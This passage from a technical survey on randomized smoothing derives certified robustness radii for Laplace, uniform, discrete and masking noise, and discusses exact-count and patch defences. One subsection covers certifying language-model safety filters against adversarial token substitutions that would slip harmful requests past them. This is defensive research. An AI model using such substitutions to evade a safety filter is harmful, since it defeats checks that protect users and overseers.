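Another case is noise with density proportional to $e^{-\|x\|_\infty/\lambda}$, with shifts measured in the ℓ1 norm. This density depends only on the largest absolute value among the noise's coordinates, so it is constant on the surface of every cube centred on the input.

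The worst step changes one coordinate, and all coordinates are equivalent, so we can take the first. The step affects the density only where the first coordinate is the largest, which has probability $1/d$. On half of these noise vectors $s=1/\lambda$, on the other half $s=-1/\lambda$, and everywhere else $s=0$. The other classes gain fastest if they hold all the vectors with $s=1/\lambda$, which have probability $1/2d$, and fill the rest of their share with vectors where $s=0$. As long as $q$ is at least $1/2d$, the rate is constant:

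$$G(q)=\frac{1}{2d\lambda},\qquad R=2d\lambda\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If $p$ is above $1-1/2d$, the other classes start with too few votes to hold all the vectors with $s=1/\lambda$. The rate is then $q/\lambda$ at first, and the radius becomes

$$\lambda(d-1)+\lambda\ln\frac{1}{2d(1-p)}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, $1-1/2d$ is 0.99984, so this second case applies only when the vote is nearly unanimous. The simpler formula is still safe there, because its radius is never larger than the second formula's.

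With a standard deviation of 0.5 per coordinate, $\lambda$ is only 0.00028, because the largest of the 3,072 coordinates is about $d\lambda$, or 0.87, in absolute value. The photograph with $p=0.948$ has a radius of 0.78. Yang and colleagues find that the radius is also a constant times $p-\tfrac12$ for most noises with cubical contours.

### When the radius is exact

The integral assumes that the other classes gain probability at the fastest possible rate at every step. The radius is exact if a single classifier can achieve that rate for the whole shift. Under Gaussian noise, the region whose probability grows fastest is a half-space. After the input moves, the same half-space still grows fastest among regions with its new probability, so a classifier that assigns it to the other classes reaches a tie exactly at the computed radius.

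For noise with density proportional to $e^{-\|z\|}$ in three dimensions, the slope $s$ is the cosine of the angle between the noise and the step, so the fastest-growing region is a cone with its tip at the input. This cone moves with the input while the classifier's region stays fixed, so no single region remains the fastest-growing one as the input moves. The cosine is uniform between −1 and 1, which gives $G(q)=q(1-q)$ and the radius $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The table compares this with the exact radius from the level set method.

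| $p$ | Exact radius | Differential method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6220 | 0.5 | 0.498 |
| 0.7286 | 1 | 0.988 |
| 0.8745 | 2 | 1.94 |
| 0.9468 | 3 | 2.88 |

The differential method never certifies too large a radius, and it loses at most 4% here. Yang and colleagues found that the gap was small in two and four dimensions and invisible in their plots for 32 and 1,024 dimensions. In high dimensions, noise vectors have nearly the same length, so a cone and a half-space contain almost the same ones.

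Heavy-tailed noise causes a similar problem. For Pareto noise, $s$ is highest just in front of the input and falls further out. The fastest-growing region is therefore a strip next to the input, but as the input moves, it passes part of any fixed strip.

### Independent coordinates and ℓ1 shifts

The formula is exact and very simple for a large family of noises, those whose coordinates are independent and share the same symmetric, log-concave density. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal, Laplace and uniform densities are log-concave, but the Pareto density is not, because it falls by a smaller and smaller fraction per unit of distance from zero.

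Let $f$ be the density of one coordinate and $F$ its distribution function. For a step in that coordinate, $s$ depends only on the coordinate's value and never falls as the value rises. The fastest-growing region therefore consists of all noise vectors beyond some cut-off $c$, and it gains probability at the rate at which noise crosses the cut-off, which is $f(c)$. Moving the cut-off by $dc$ also changes $q$ by $f(c)\,dc$. The two densities cancel, as they did for Gaussian noise, and the radius is

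$$R=F^{-1}(p)$$

This is the one-dimensional quantile at $p$, the value that a single coordinate of the noise falls below with probability $p$. It does not depend on the number of coordinates.

A classifier that looks at only one coordinate shows that the radius is exact. Suppose it returns $c$ whenever that coordinate of the noisy input is below $x_i + F^{-1}(p)$, where $x_i$ is the coordinate's original value. It returns $c$ with probability $p$ at the original input, and increasing the input's coordinate by $F^{-1}(p)$ lowers this probability to $1/2$, a tie.

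The same classifier sets an upper limit for any symmetric noise, with or without independent coordinates, because a change to a single coordinate has the same size in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. For the noise $e^{-\|x\|_\infty/\lambda}$, this limit exceeds the formula by less than a millionth for the photograph at CIFAR-10 size. In two dimensions, with $\lambda=1$ and $p=0.75$, the formula gives 1 and the limit is 1.146, so the true radius lies between them.

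Uniform noise needs a more general version of the theorem because its density drops abruptly at the edge. Yang and colleagues state that version for a "convex" density. This must be a mistake for "log-concave", since no convex function on the whole real line integrates to 1.

### Laplace noise and its two cases

A coordinate of Laplace noise has density proportional to $e^{-|t|/b}$. Its quantile at $p$ gives the ℓ1 radius, which Teng and colleagues first derived in 2019:

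$$R=-b\ln\big(2(1-p)\big)$$

The logarithm can be derived with the differential method. The slope $s$ is $1/b$ on half of the noise and $-1/b$ on the other half, so $G(q)=q/b$ for $q$ up to one half. The other classes' share therefore grows at a rate of at most $1/b$ times its current size, so a shift of size $r$ multiplies it by at most $e^{r/b}$. The prediction cannot change as long as $(1-p)\,e^{r/b}$ is below one half.

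Zhang and colleagues give the fixed-shift bound for every $r$. It has two cases because the likelihood ratio is constant in two regions and varies between them. The table shows these regions for a shift of $r$ in one coordinate, which is the worst ℓ1 shift. Here $t$ is the noise in that coordinate.

| Region | Before the shift | After the shift | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t\le0$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12e^{-r/b}$ | $e^{-r/b}$ |
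| $0<t<r$ | $\tfrac12(1-e^{-r/b})$ | $\tfrac12(1-e^{-r/b})$ | Rises from $e^{-r/b}$ to $e^{r/b}$ |
| $t\ge r$ | $\tfrac12e^{-r/b}$ | $\tfrac12$ | $e^{r/b}$ |

The worst-case classifier fills its quota $p$ from the top row down.

- If $p$ is at least $1-\tfrac12e^{-r/b}$, the quota covers the first two regions and ends in the last one, where the ratio is constant. The bound is $1-e^{r/b}(1-p)$.
- If $p$ is smaller but still at least one half, the quota ends in the middle region, where the ratio varies. The bound is $\dfrac{e^{-r/b}}{4(1-p)}$.

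The cases switch exactly at the certified radius. The quota ends in the last region for shorter shifts, where the bound is above one half, and in the middle region for longer shifts, where the bound is below one half. For example, if $p=0.948$ and $b=0.354$ (a standard deviation of 0.5), the radius is 0.80. The bound is 79% at a shift of 0.5 and 28% at a shift of 1.0, compared with 73% and 35% for Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation.

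### Uniform noise as overlapping cubes

Let the noise be uniform between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ in each coordinate, so that the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length $2\gamma$. A shift moves the cube, and the two cubes overlap in a box with sides $2\gamma-|\delta_i|$. The share of the original cube that is lost is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^d\left(1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2\gamma}\right)\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^d\frac{|\delta_i|}{2\gamma}=\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\gamma}$$

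*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) proves the inequality one coordinate at a time. Multiplying the product by another factor $1-|\delta_i|/2\gamma$ lowers it by at most $|\delta_i|/2\gamma$, because the product so far is at most 1. If the shift changes only one coordinate, there is only one such factor and the two sides are equal, so a one-coordinate shift is the worst.

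As in the two-coordinate example, the fixed-shift bound is $p$ minus the lost share. It stays above one half for every shift of ℓ1 size below

$$R=2\gamma\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Lee and colleagues derived this radius in 2019 but considered it inadequate, because it cannot exceed $\gamma$ even if the vote is unanimous.

The overlap argument limits how much any class's share can change, so it also gives a radius that uses the runner-up's share, $\gamma(p_A-p_B)$. If "panda" has a share of 0.60 and no other class has more than 0.10, this radius is $0.5\gamma$, while the simpler formula gives $0.2\gamma$. Levine and Feizi show that the same limit holds for a noise that randomly splits the brightness range instead of adding to each number, and that this noise allows an exact count of the votes.

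Against ℓ∞ shifts, uniform noise does badly. The worst shift changes all $d$ coordinates by $r$ and leaves an overlap of only $(1-r/2\gamma)^d$. Lee and colleagues obtain the exact radius

$$2\gamma\left(1-\left(\tfrac32-p\right)^{1/d}\right)$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with $p=0.948$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, this radius is less than a tenth of one brightness level. Gaussian noise gives a radius of 3.7 levels. For Laplace noise, the differential method gives about $b\,\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt d$, or 2.6 levels.

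Uniform noise on a ball has an exact formula for the certified ℓ2 radius, which follows from the overlap of two balls. In the same example, the radius is 0.59, compared with 0.81 for Gaussian noise. It is smaller because the worst-case classifier can return $c$ on all the noisy copies that cannot occur after the shift. Most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so there are many such copies.

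### Comparing the ℓ1 radii

For a fair comparison, Yang and colleagues give the noises equal strength, measured by the standard deviation per coordinate. A standard deviation of 0.5 means $\sigma=0.5$ for Gaussian noise, $b=0.354$ for Laplace noise and $\gamma=0.866$ for uniform noise. The last row of the table is for the highest $p$ that can be established with 100,000 noisy copies.

| $p$ | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
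|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.948 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| 0.999931 | 1.91 | 3.14 | 0.87 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius for $p$ below about 0.933, Laplace noise for $p$ above about 0.954, and Gaussian noise only in between. When $p$ is near $\tfrac12$, the radius is about $p-\tfrac12$ divided by the density of one noise coordinate at zero. This density is 0.58 for uniform, 0.80 for Gaussian and 1.41 for Laplace noise, so uniform noise gives the largest radius. When $p$ is near 1, the radius depends mainly on the tails of the noise, and Laplace noise has the heaviest tails.

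The table uses the same $p$ for every noise, but a network may reach a different $p$ under each one, so the table does not predict certified accuracy. The radii also cover different sets of shifts. The Gaussian radius also holds for ℓ2 shifts of the same size, but under uniform noise with $p=0.948$, an ℓ2 shift of length 0.019 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is enough to tie the vote.

### What each formula replaces

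In the next table, "Both" means that neither the worst-classifier stage nor the worst-shift stage needs a search, so bisection over the radius is also unnecessary. Every noise in the table still needs the probability stage.

| Noise | Shift norm | Radius | Tightness | Stages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ℓ1 or ℓ2 | $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ | Exact | Both |
| Independent log-concave | ℓ1 | $F^{-1}(p)$ | Exact | Both |
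| Laplace | ℓ1 | $-b\ln(2(1-p))$ | Exact | Both |
| Uniform on a cube | ℓ1 | $2\gamma(p-\tfrac12)$ | Exact | Both |
| Uniform on a cube | ℓ∞ | $2\gamma(1-(\tfrac32-p)^{1/d})$ | Exact | Both |
| Uniform on a ball | ℓ2 | From the overlap of two balls | Exact | Both |
| Exponential in the ℓ∞ norm | ℓ1 | $2d\lambda(p-\tfrac12)$ for $p\le1-\tfrac1{2d}$ | Lower bound, nearly exact for images | Both |
| Exponential in the ℓ2 norm | ℓ2 | $\lambda\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for $d=3$, inverse Beta function for other $d$ | Lower bound, nearly exact for images | Both |
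| Independent Pareto | ℓ1 | One-dimensional integral | Lower bound | Both |
| Other spherical noise that thins out with distance | ℓ2 | Lookup table | Exact up to numerical error | Worst-shift only |

Even an exact radius allows for shifts that no image can undergo, because brightness values lie between 0 and 1 and an adversary cannot change any of them by more than 1. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) derives ℓ1 formulas that use this constraint and reports significantly better certificates with the same noise and networks.

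With uniform noise, such a gain can come from the limited brightness range. At a standard deviation of 2, which is within the range that Yang and colleagues tested, $2\gamma$ is 6.93, and $p=0.948$ gives a radius of 3.10. Shifting a single number by 3.10 would tie the vote, but it would leave the brightness range. The worst shift that stays inside the range changes as few numbers as possible, each by up to 1. After three full changes, the noise distributions around the original and shifted images overlap by $(1-1/6.93)^3$, or 63%. The vote ties when the overlap falls to 55.2%, which takes a further change of 0.82 in a fourth number, so the radius is 3.82 instead of 3.10. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the radius is only 0.78, so this argument doesn't increase it for an image that contains a fully black or white value, because that value can change by 0.78 and stay in range.

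## What changes when the noise is discrete?

A word in a sentence, a link in a social network and a yes-or-no feature of a molecule cannot change slightly, so it is natural to measure an attack by the number of coordinates it changes, the ℓ0 norm. Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, and noise that replaces values at random suits them better. Such noise also suits images when an attacker can completely repaint a few pixels. With this noise, the likelihood ratio takes only finitely many values, so the worst-classifier stage becomes the greedy algorithm, and the remaining work is to count the noisy copies that share each ratio.

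### Keep a value or replace it

Suppose each coordinate takes one of $K+1$ values. The noise of Lee and colleagues keeps a coordinate with probability $a$ and changes it to each of the $K$ other values with probability $b=(1-a)/K$. (They write α for $a$, but α is the failure probability here.) The bit-flip example had $K=1$ and $a=0.8$.

This noise treats all coordinates alike and all values alike. Reordering the coordinates and renaming the values within each one therefore leaves every probability unchanged, and can turn the original input into all zeros and the altered input into $r$ ones followed by zeros. The fixed-shift bound thus depends only on $r$, the number of changed coordinates. Increasing $r$ cannot raise the bound, because a classifier can ignore the extra coordinates. The worst shift is therefore one that changes as many coordinates as allowed, so the worst-shift stage is unnecessary.

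### Counting the noisy copies

Lee and colleagues sort noisy copies into regions by the number of coordinates $u$ in which a copy differs from the original input and the number $v$ in which it differs from the altered input. A copy has probability $a^{d-u}b^u$ before the shift and $a^{d-v}b^v$ after it, so every copy in a region has the same likelihood ratio, $(b/a)^{v-u}$. The greedy algorithm also needs the number of copies in each region.

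To count them, let $i$ be the number of replaced coordinates among the $d-r$ that the adversary left alone. There are $\binom{d-r}{i}K^i$ ways to choose and fill them. Among the $r$ changed coordinates, let $j$ show neither the original nor the new value, which leaves $K-1$ options for each. Then $u-i-j$ of them show the new value and $v-i-j$ the original one. These three groups must add up to $r$, so $j=u+v-2i-r$, and the size of the region is

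$$\sum_i\binom{d-r}{i}K^i\ \frac{r!}{(u-i-j)!\,(v-i-j)!\,j!}\,(K-1)^j$$

where the sum covers every $i$ for which no factorial has a negative argument.

For ImageNet images, these counts are enormous and the probabilities tiny. With $a=0.2$, the noise leaves an image unchanged with probability about $10^{-105{,}000}$, far too small for an ordinary floating-point number. Logarithms would avoid the underflow, but Lee and colleagues reject them because the rounding errors would be uncontrollable. They instead restrict $a$ to whole percentages, so that every probability is a whole number divided by $(100K)^d$ and they can compute with exact integer arithmetic. When a division leaves a remainder, they round so that the required $p$ is slightly too high, which keeps the certificate sound.

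As in the bit-flip example, the calculation works backwards from each $r$ to find the $p$ at which the vote would tie after $r$ changes. These thresholds are stored and, like the tables for continuous noise, apply to every network and every input of that size.

Each threshold took less than a second for handwritten digits, compared with the four days at ImageNet size. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, showed that most of this counting is unnecessary. As in the bit-flip example, the unchanged coordinates cancel in the ratio, so only the $r$ changed ones matter. The ratio depends on how many more of them have the original value than the new one, which leaves $2r+1$ regions regardless of image size. The calculation took 2.5 milliseconds and gave the same certified accuracies.

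With 256 brightness levels and $a=0.2$, this version can be worked out by hand. If the adversary changes one number, its original value appears in 20% of noisy copies before the shift and 0.3% after it, while its new value appears in 0.3% before and 20% after. The other 79.7% of copies show one of the remaining 254 levels and are equally likely before and after. The worst classifier first assigns the top class to the copies with the original value. It then adds 49.7% from the equally likely copies, which brings the top class to a 50% tie after the shift, so $p$ must exceed $0.2+0.497=0.697$. The table gives the threshold for up to four changes and the number of unanimous copies that would establish it at a failure probability of 0.001.

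| Changed numbers | $p$ must exceed | Unanimous copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.697 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.854 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 326 |
| 4 | 0.9949 | 1,361 |

### Comparison with Gaussian noise

The ℓ2 radius of Gaussian noise also covers ℓ0 changes, and for black-and-white images both this certificate and the discrete one can apply to the same network. Adding Gaussian noise to a pixel and rounding the result to 0 or 1 is the same as keeping the pixel with probability $\Phi(0.5/\sigma)$ and flipping it otherwise. Keeping it with probability 0.8 corresponds to $\sigma=0.594$. To certify one changed pixel, the Gaussian formula then requires $p$ above 0.954, while the discrete calculation requires only 0.875. The Gaussian threshold is higher because it must also hold for classifiers that receive the unrounded values, whereas this network receives only the rounded ones.

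On handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues found that their smoothed network had an average certified radius of 3.46 pixels with the discrete certificate and 1.80 with the Gaussian one. A network trained and smoothed with Gaussian noise reached 2.38. On ImageNet, they used the same type of network and training as Cohen and colleagues, changed only the noise, and reported each method's best result at each radius.

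| Changed numbers | Discrete noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 23.4% | 17.0% |
| 7 | 17.6% | 13.8% |

The second row covers any change to one colour pixel. Seven numbers are a tiny part of the 150,528 in a photograph, and an attacker with a visible sticker would change far more than seven.

### Treating zeros and ones differently

Flipping zeros and ones with the same probability adds too many ones to sparse data. Bojchevski and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, a citation network with about 2,800 nodes and an average of six links per node. Flipping each possible link with 1% probability would add about 28 random links per node. They therefore flip zeros with a small probability $q_0$ and ones with a larger probability $q_1$, and they certify separate numbers of additions and deletions.

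With $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions, there are only $r_a+r_d+1$ regions, one for each possible number of flips among the changed coordinates. This number is a sum of independent coin tosses with two different probabilities, and its distribution can be computed recursively. The regions are already ordered by their ratios, so no sorting is needed. The bound depends only on $r_a$ and $r_d$, but a certificate for any $r$ changes must hold for all $r+1$ ways of dividing $r$ between additions and deletions.

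With $q_0=0.01$ and $q_1=0.6$, certifying one deletion requires $p$ above 0.697, and certifying one addition requires $p$ above 0.825. The thresholds rise to 0.959 for five deletions and 0.9995 for five additions. Additions are harder to certify because an added 1 survives the noise in 40% of copies, while the noise creates a 1 in the same position in only 1% of copies of the original input. The worst-case classifier can change its answer on copies containing that 1 while losing almost none of its original $p$.

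Bojchevski and colleagues tested a graph neural network, which classifies nodes using their links and features, on Cora-ML with a million noisy copies. When zeros and ones both flipped with probability 0.1, the average certificate covered 2.03 changed features per node. When zeros flipped with probability $q_0=0.01$ and ones with probability $q_1=0.6$, it covered 9.99 deletions or 3.38 additions. Setting $q_0=0$ and $q_1=0.8$ raised the deletions to 18.66 but lowered the additions to 2.14. With that noise, even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than three additions, because the probability that the noise removes all $r$ added ones is $0.8^r$, which drops below one half at $r=4$.

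### Safety filters for text

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify detectors that flag harmful requests to a language model when an adversary substitutes $r$ of the input's tokens, which are words or parts of words. They solve the worst-classifier stage as a fractional knapsack problem for two noises, both of which replace each token with probability $\beta$. The first replaces it with a random token, which is the noise of Lee and colleagues with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens in place of brightness levels. The second replaces it with a blank, or mask.

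Masking leaves only two likelihood ratios. If the noise masks all $r$ substituted tokens, the copy is equally likely before and after the attack. Any other copy shows at least one original token that the attack removed, so it cannot occur afterwards. The bound is therefore

$$p-(1-\beta^r)$$

Even a unanimous vote guarantees only $\beta^r$. With 25% masking and a threshold of one half, no vote can certify a single substituted token.

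Chen and colleagues get larger radii by lowering the threshold to $4.6\times10^{-5}$, so that the filter flags a request if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. Since $0.25^7$ is above this threshold and $0.25^8$ is below it, 25% masking can certify up to seven tokens. They chose the threshold so that harmless test prompts would pass, but did not independently estimate the false-alarm rate. When they tested several noise settings, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero for both kinds of noise.

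Random replacement has no such ceiling, because any copy that can be drawn before the attack can also be drawn after it. Chen and colleagues prove that at the same $p$ and any practical $\beta$, replacement's certified radius is never smaller than masking's, and that this advantage vanishes as the vocabulary grows. But a detector may reach a lower $p$ on randomly replaced tokens. With a Llama-3-8B detector and $\beta=0.1$, masking certified an average of 1.82 tokens and replacement 1.54. With GPT-4o, masking averaged 2.00 and replacement 2.02.

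These experiments used 50 harmful requests and a million noisy copies of each. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that, on average, a request is sure to stay harmful only under substitutions of up to 2.12 tokens. A much larger certified radius would therefore force the filter to flag some harmless text. The radius is also easy to inflate. If the noise replaces every token in the region open to attack, the radius becomes infinite, because the detector's answer no longer depends on the original tokens there.

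Chen and colleagues also formulate a version of the knapsack without coin tosses, which can give a higher bound. Solving it may take exponential time, and all their reported radii come from the fractional version.

### Combining two kinds of noise

Scholten and colleagues consider adversaries who change only a few parts of an input, such as three pixels, by a limited amount. Their hierarchical smoothing selects each part with probability $s$ and adds noise only to the selected parts. It also gives the classifier the list of selected parts, which simplifies the proof. With probability $\Delta=1-s^r$, the noise skips at least one of the $r$ changed parts. The noisy copy then shows that part's exact value, so it can come from either the original input or the changed one, but not both. Their certificate adds two small steps to an existing one.

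1. Subtract $\Delta$ from $p$ and divide by $1-\Delta$.
2. Run the existing certificate for the noise on the $r$ changed parts.
3. Multiply the resulting bound by $1-\Delta$ and compare it with one half.

If the noise masks the selected parts, this gives the masking bound again. With Gaussian noise, $s=0.85$, three changed pixels and $p=0.99$, $\Delta$ is 0.386, the transformed probability is 0.984 and the radius is 1.24σ. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing gives 2.33σ at the same $p$. Any gain over ordinary smoothing must come from the network, which receives 15% of the pixels without noise and can therefore tolerate a larger σ. Scholten and colleagues tested this method on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against changes to three pixels with an ℓ2 length of 0.35. It gave better combinations of certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images than Gaussian noise on every pixel or masking.

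Other inputs mix types, such as an image with a caption. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (May 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the continuous part and discrete noise to the rest. The likelihood ratio of a noisy copy is the product of the two parts' ratios. Let $\gamma(z)$ be the ratio of a discrete value $z$, and let the continuous shift have length $\epsilon$. The threshold solves

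$$\sum_z\Pr[z]\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{\kappa}{\gamma(z)}\right)=p$$

The left side rises smoothly with $\kappa$, so bisection finds the unique solution and the worst classifier does not need to randomize. The bound is the same sum, but with the probabilities of $z$ after the discrete change and a minus sign before $\epsilon/2\sigma$. The worst continuous shift always has the full length $\epsilon$. One repeats the calculation for each allowed discrete change and takes the lowest bound. If symmetry makes all the bounds equal, one calculation is enough.

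Certifying the discrete and continuous parts separately does not guarantee robustness when both change at once. Suppose $p=0.9$, the input contains one yes-or-no value that the noise keeps with probability 0.8, and $\epsilon=0.5\sigma$. Changing only that value leaves at least 60% of the votes, and shifting only the continuous part leaves at least 78%. If the adversary does both, $\kappa=3.5$ and the lower bound drops to 45%, so the vote can flip.

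The paper applies this to a safety filter on 400 memes whose image and text are each harmless alone but harmful together. With 10,000 copies and the threshold of Chen and colleagues, the average certified image radius was 3.76 if the attacker could also append one token, compared with 3.99 if the text was fixed. (The averages cover 100 memes for which at least one method certified something.) These radii are large mostly because the threshold is low, so the Gaussian formula certifies 3.9σ even when only half of the noisy copies are classified as harmful. Certification took about 500 seconds per meme on an NVIDIA H100, including less than one second to solve for the threshold and the bound.

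### Running every case

The probability stage draws samples because there are usually too many noisy copies to run the network on all of them. A black-and-white digit of 784 pixels has about $10^{236}$ possible copies. If the noise can produce only a few hundred or a few thousand copies, one can run the network on every copy and count the results. The probability $p$ is then exact, the failure probability is zero, and the same count gives the runner-up's share.

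Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, do this for an attacker who can change the pixels in one $m$ by $m$ square anywhere in the image. They classify the image from a vertical strip $k$ pixels wide, with everything else hidden. A strip can start at any column, wrapping around the edge, so a CIFAR-10 image has only 32 strips. The square touches $m+k-1$ of them. With a 5-pixel square and 4-pixel strips, the attacker can change up to eight votes. Each changed vote can cut the lead by two, so a lead of 16 votes is enough for a certificate, or 17 if a tie would go to the other class.

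Keeping scattered pixels instead of a strip would work much worse. There would be too many combinations to run, and the square would be more likely to touch at least one of the pixels. In an 8-by-8 image, a 3-by-3 square touches at least one of four random pixels with probability 46%, compared with 25% for a 2-by-2 block.

Against 5-by-5 squares on CIFAR-10, the method certified 57.6% of images and classified 83.8% of unaltered images correctly. Against 42-by-42 squares on ImageNet, it certified 13.9% and classified 44.6% of unaltered images correctly. An earlier defence without a proof classified 71% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, so hiding most of the picture lowers accuracy considerably. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) also objects that the guarantee assumes a patch of known size, whereas defects in medical images can be irregular and appear in several places.

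In 2021 Levine and Feizi removed the sampling for ℓ1 shifts, which can alter every pixel. For each number $x_i$ in the image, their noise draws a splitting point uniformly between 0 and $2\gamma$. If the point lies between 0 and 1, it cuts the brightness range in two, and the noisy value is the middle of the piece that contains $x_i$. Otherwise the noisy value is 0.5. For $\gamma$ below one half there are several cuts. An attacker's change $\delta_i$ affects the noisy value only if the splitting point falls between the old and new brightness, which has probability $|\delta_i|/(2\gamma)$. The probability that any noisy value changes is at most the sum of these probabilities, $\|\delta\|_1/(2\gamma)$. This gives the same radius as uniform noise.

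The sum is a valid limit even if the splitting points depend on one another, so a single random number can determine all of them. The guarantee for ordinary uniform noise can fail when the noise is shared this way. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample in which the same noise value, between −0.5 and 0.5, is added to two numbers. Their classifier returns 1 when the first noisy number exceeds the second by more than 0.4. It always returns 1 at (0.8, 0.2) and never at (0.6, 0.4), because shared noise leaves the difference unchanged. The ℓ1 distance between the points is 0.4, but the uniform formula would certify a radius of 0.5.

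Using the same splitting point for every pixel would be valid, but with a large $\gamma$, all the points would usually fall above 1 together and turn the whole image grey. Levine and Feizi therefore give each pixel a fixed random offset. They choose the offsets before using the classifier and store them with it. Brightness takes 256 levels, so the number that all pixels share needs only $255\times2\gamma$ values.

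| Method | Runs, CIFAR-10 image | Runs, 224-by-224 image |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical strips | 32 | 224 |
| Square blocks | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Splitting noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 441 | 441 |
| Splitting noise, standard deviation 3.5 | 3,091 | 3,091 |
| Sampling with CERTIFY | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The standard deviations are those of uniform noise with the same $\gamma$. At a standard deviation of 3.5, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.41 seconds, compared with 13.44 seconds for sampled uniform noise. Certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 4 rose from 27% to 36%. Some of this gain comes from the noise itself, because a network must learn to ignore a wide range of meaningless values under strong uniform noise but only the value 0.5 under splitting noise. The exact count requires inputs with a limited number of levels, which ordinary image files satisfy, and the number of runs grows with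 the noise. Levine and Feizi left open whether the approach extends to other norms.

For some classifiers, $p$ can be computed exactly even when the noise has an enormous number of outcomes, as with the decision trees that Lee and colleagues trained on molecules. Suppose a tree predicts "active" if feature A is present, and otherwise checks feature B and predicts "active" if B is present. If a molecule has both features and the noise keeps each independently with probability 0.8, the tree predicts "active" with probability $0.8+0.2\times0.8=0.96$. For a larger tree, one pass from the leaves to the root gives $p$ without sampling any noisy copies. This method requires that no tree use a feature more than once. Ordinary decision trees don't follow this rule, so Lee and colleagues had to build it into the training.

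## Which noise certifies the largest radius?

The certified radius has a simple formula for Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, but many other noise distributions require tables or numerical searches. That extra work is worthwhile only if it certifies more images. Against ℓ2 shifts, many distributions perform as well as the Gaussian, but none has clearly done better. Against ℓ1 shifts, uniform noise performs best by a wide margin, and it also has the simplest formula.

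One noise distribution can certify a larger radius than another for two reasons. It can give a larger radius at the same $p$, which depends only on the geometry of the noise and the norm, or the network can classify noisy inputs more consistently under it, which raises $p$. For example, to certify an ℓ1 radius of 4 with a standard deviation of 3.5, $p$ must exceed 0.83 under uniform noise, 0.87 under Gaussian noise and 0.90 under Laplace noise. Uniform noise requires the lowest $p$ here, but a network that reached 0.92 under Laplace noise and only 0.80 under uniform noise would still certify a larger radius with Laplace.

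### The best shape

Suppose the noise is uniform inside some shape. When the input moves, the shape moves with it, and in the worst case the winning class loses probability equal to the fraction of the old shape that the new one doesn't cover. For a small step, this fraction is the step length times the area of the shape's projection along the step, divided by the shape's volume. If $p$ is slightly above one half, the certified radius is $p-\tfrac12$ divided by the loss per unit of distance in the worst direction, so a shape with a lower worst-case loss certifies a larger radius. The table gives this loss for shapes of volume 1.

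| Shape | Coordinates | ℓ1 shifts | ℓ2 shifts | ℓ∞ shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Disk | 2 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Square standing on a corner | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Cube | 3,072 | 1 | 55 | 3,072 |
| Ball | 3,072 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 91 |

In two dimensions, a different shape is best for each norm. Yang and colleagues prove that the best shape is always the norm's Wulff crystal, named after George Wulff, who studied the equilibrium shapes of crystals in 1901. If the norm's unit ball has finitely many corners, the crystal consists of all points obtained by multiplying each corner by a number between −1 and 1 and adding the results. The corners of the ℓ1 ball lie on the coordinate axes, so they generate a cube. The coordinates of each corner of the ℓ∞ ball all have the same absolute value, and these corners generate a tilted square in two dimensions, a twelve-sided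 solid called a rhombic dodecahedron in three, and a zonotope with no simpler description in higher dimensions. For the ℓ2 norm, the crystal is a ball.

The proof is based on surface energy. When a shape moves by a small step, each patch of its surface sweeps out a volume that depends on the angle between the patch and the step. Averaged over all corner directions, the volume swept per unit area depends only on the patch's orientation, like the surface tension of a crystal. Among shapes of equal volume, the Wulff crystal has the smallest average swept volume over its whole surface. Any shape's worst direction sweeps out at least as much volume as the average, and for the crystal the two are equal because symmetry makes every corner direction sweep out the same volume. Any other shape of equal volume therefore has a worst direction that sweeps out at least as much volume as the crystal's.

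The result extends to noise that is not uniform. Among symmetric densities whose level sets enclose given volumes, the one with crystal-shaped level sets has the lowest growth rate at $p=\tfrac12$. The theorem applies only near this value, where the smoothed classifier barely gets the input right. At $p=0.99$, Laplace noise gives a larger ℓ1 radius than uniform noise of the same standard deviation. The theorem also compares densities with equal level-set volumes, not equal standard deviations. A cube of volume 1 has a standard deviation of 0.289 per coordinate, and a ball of volume 1 in many dimensions has 0.242. If the standard deviations are equal, the ball's disadvantage against ℓ1 shifts falls from a factor of 1.65 to 1.38.

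### Uniform noise against ℓ1 shifts

Yang and colleagues used the same method to train networks on images with each kind of noise, then certified them with 100,000 noisy copies. For each noise and radius, they reported the best result over a range of standard deviations. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet.

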